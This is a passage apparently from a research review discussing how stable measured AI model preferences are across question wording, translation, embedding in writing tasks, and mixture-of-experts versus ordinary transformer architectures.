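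Only the question format has had much direct testing. The utilities Mazeika and colleagues measured stayed stable when the questions were reworded and, as Trhlik and colleagues note, when they were translated into seven languages, but changed when the choice was part of a larger writing task. However, these tests mainly compare a model with itself. To find out how much of the agreement between models comes from the format, researchers would have to measure whether different models agree less when they choose in the course of other work.

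Several studies included mixture-of-experts models alongside ordinary transformers, and two comment on the difference. Huang and colleagues found that the favourite destinations settled quickly in both, and Trhlik and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were not distinctly more or less sensitive to the setting. Neither result isolates the effect of architecture, because the models also differed in developer, size and training data, and mixture-of-experts models are normally transformers themselves.
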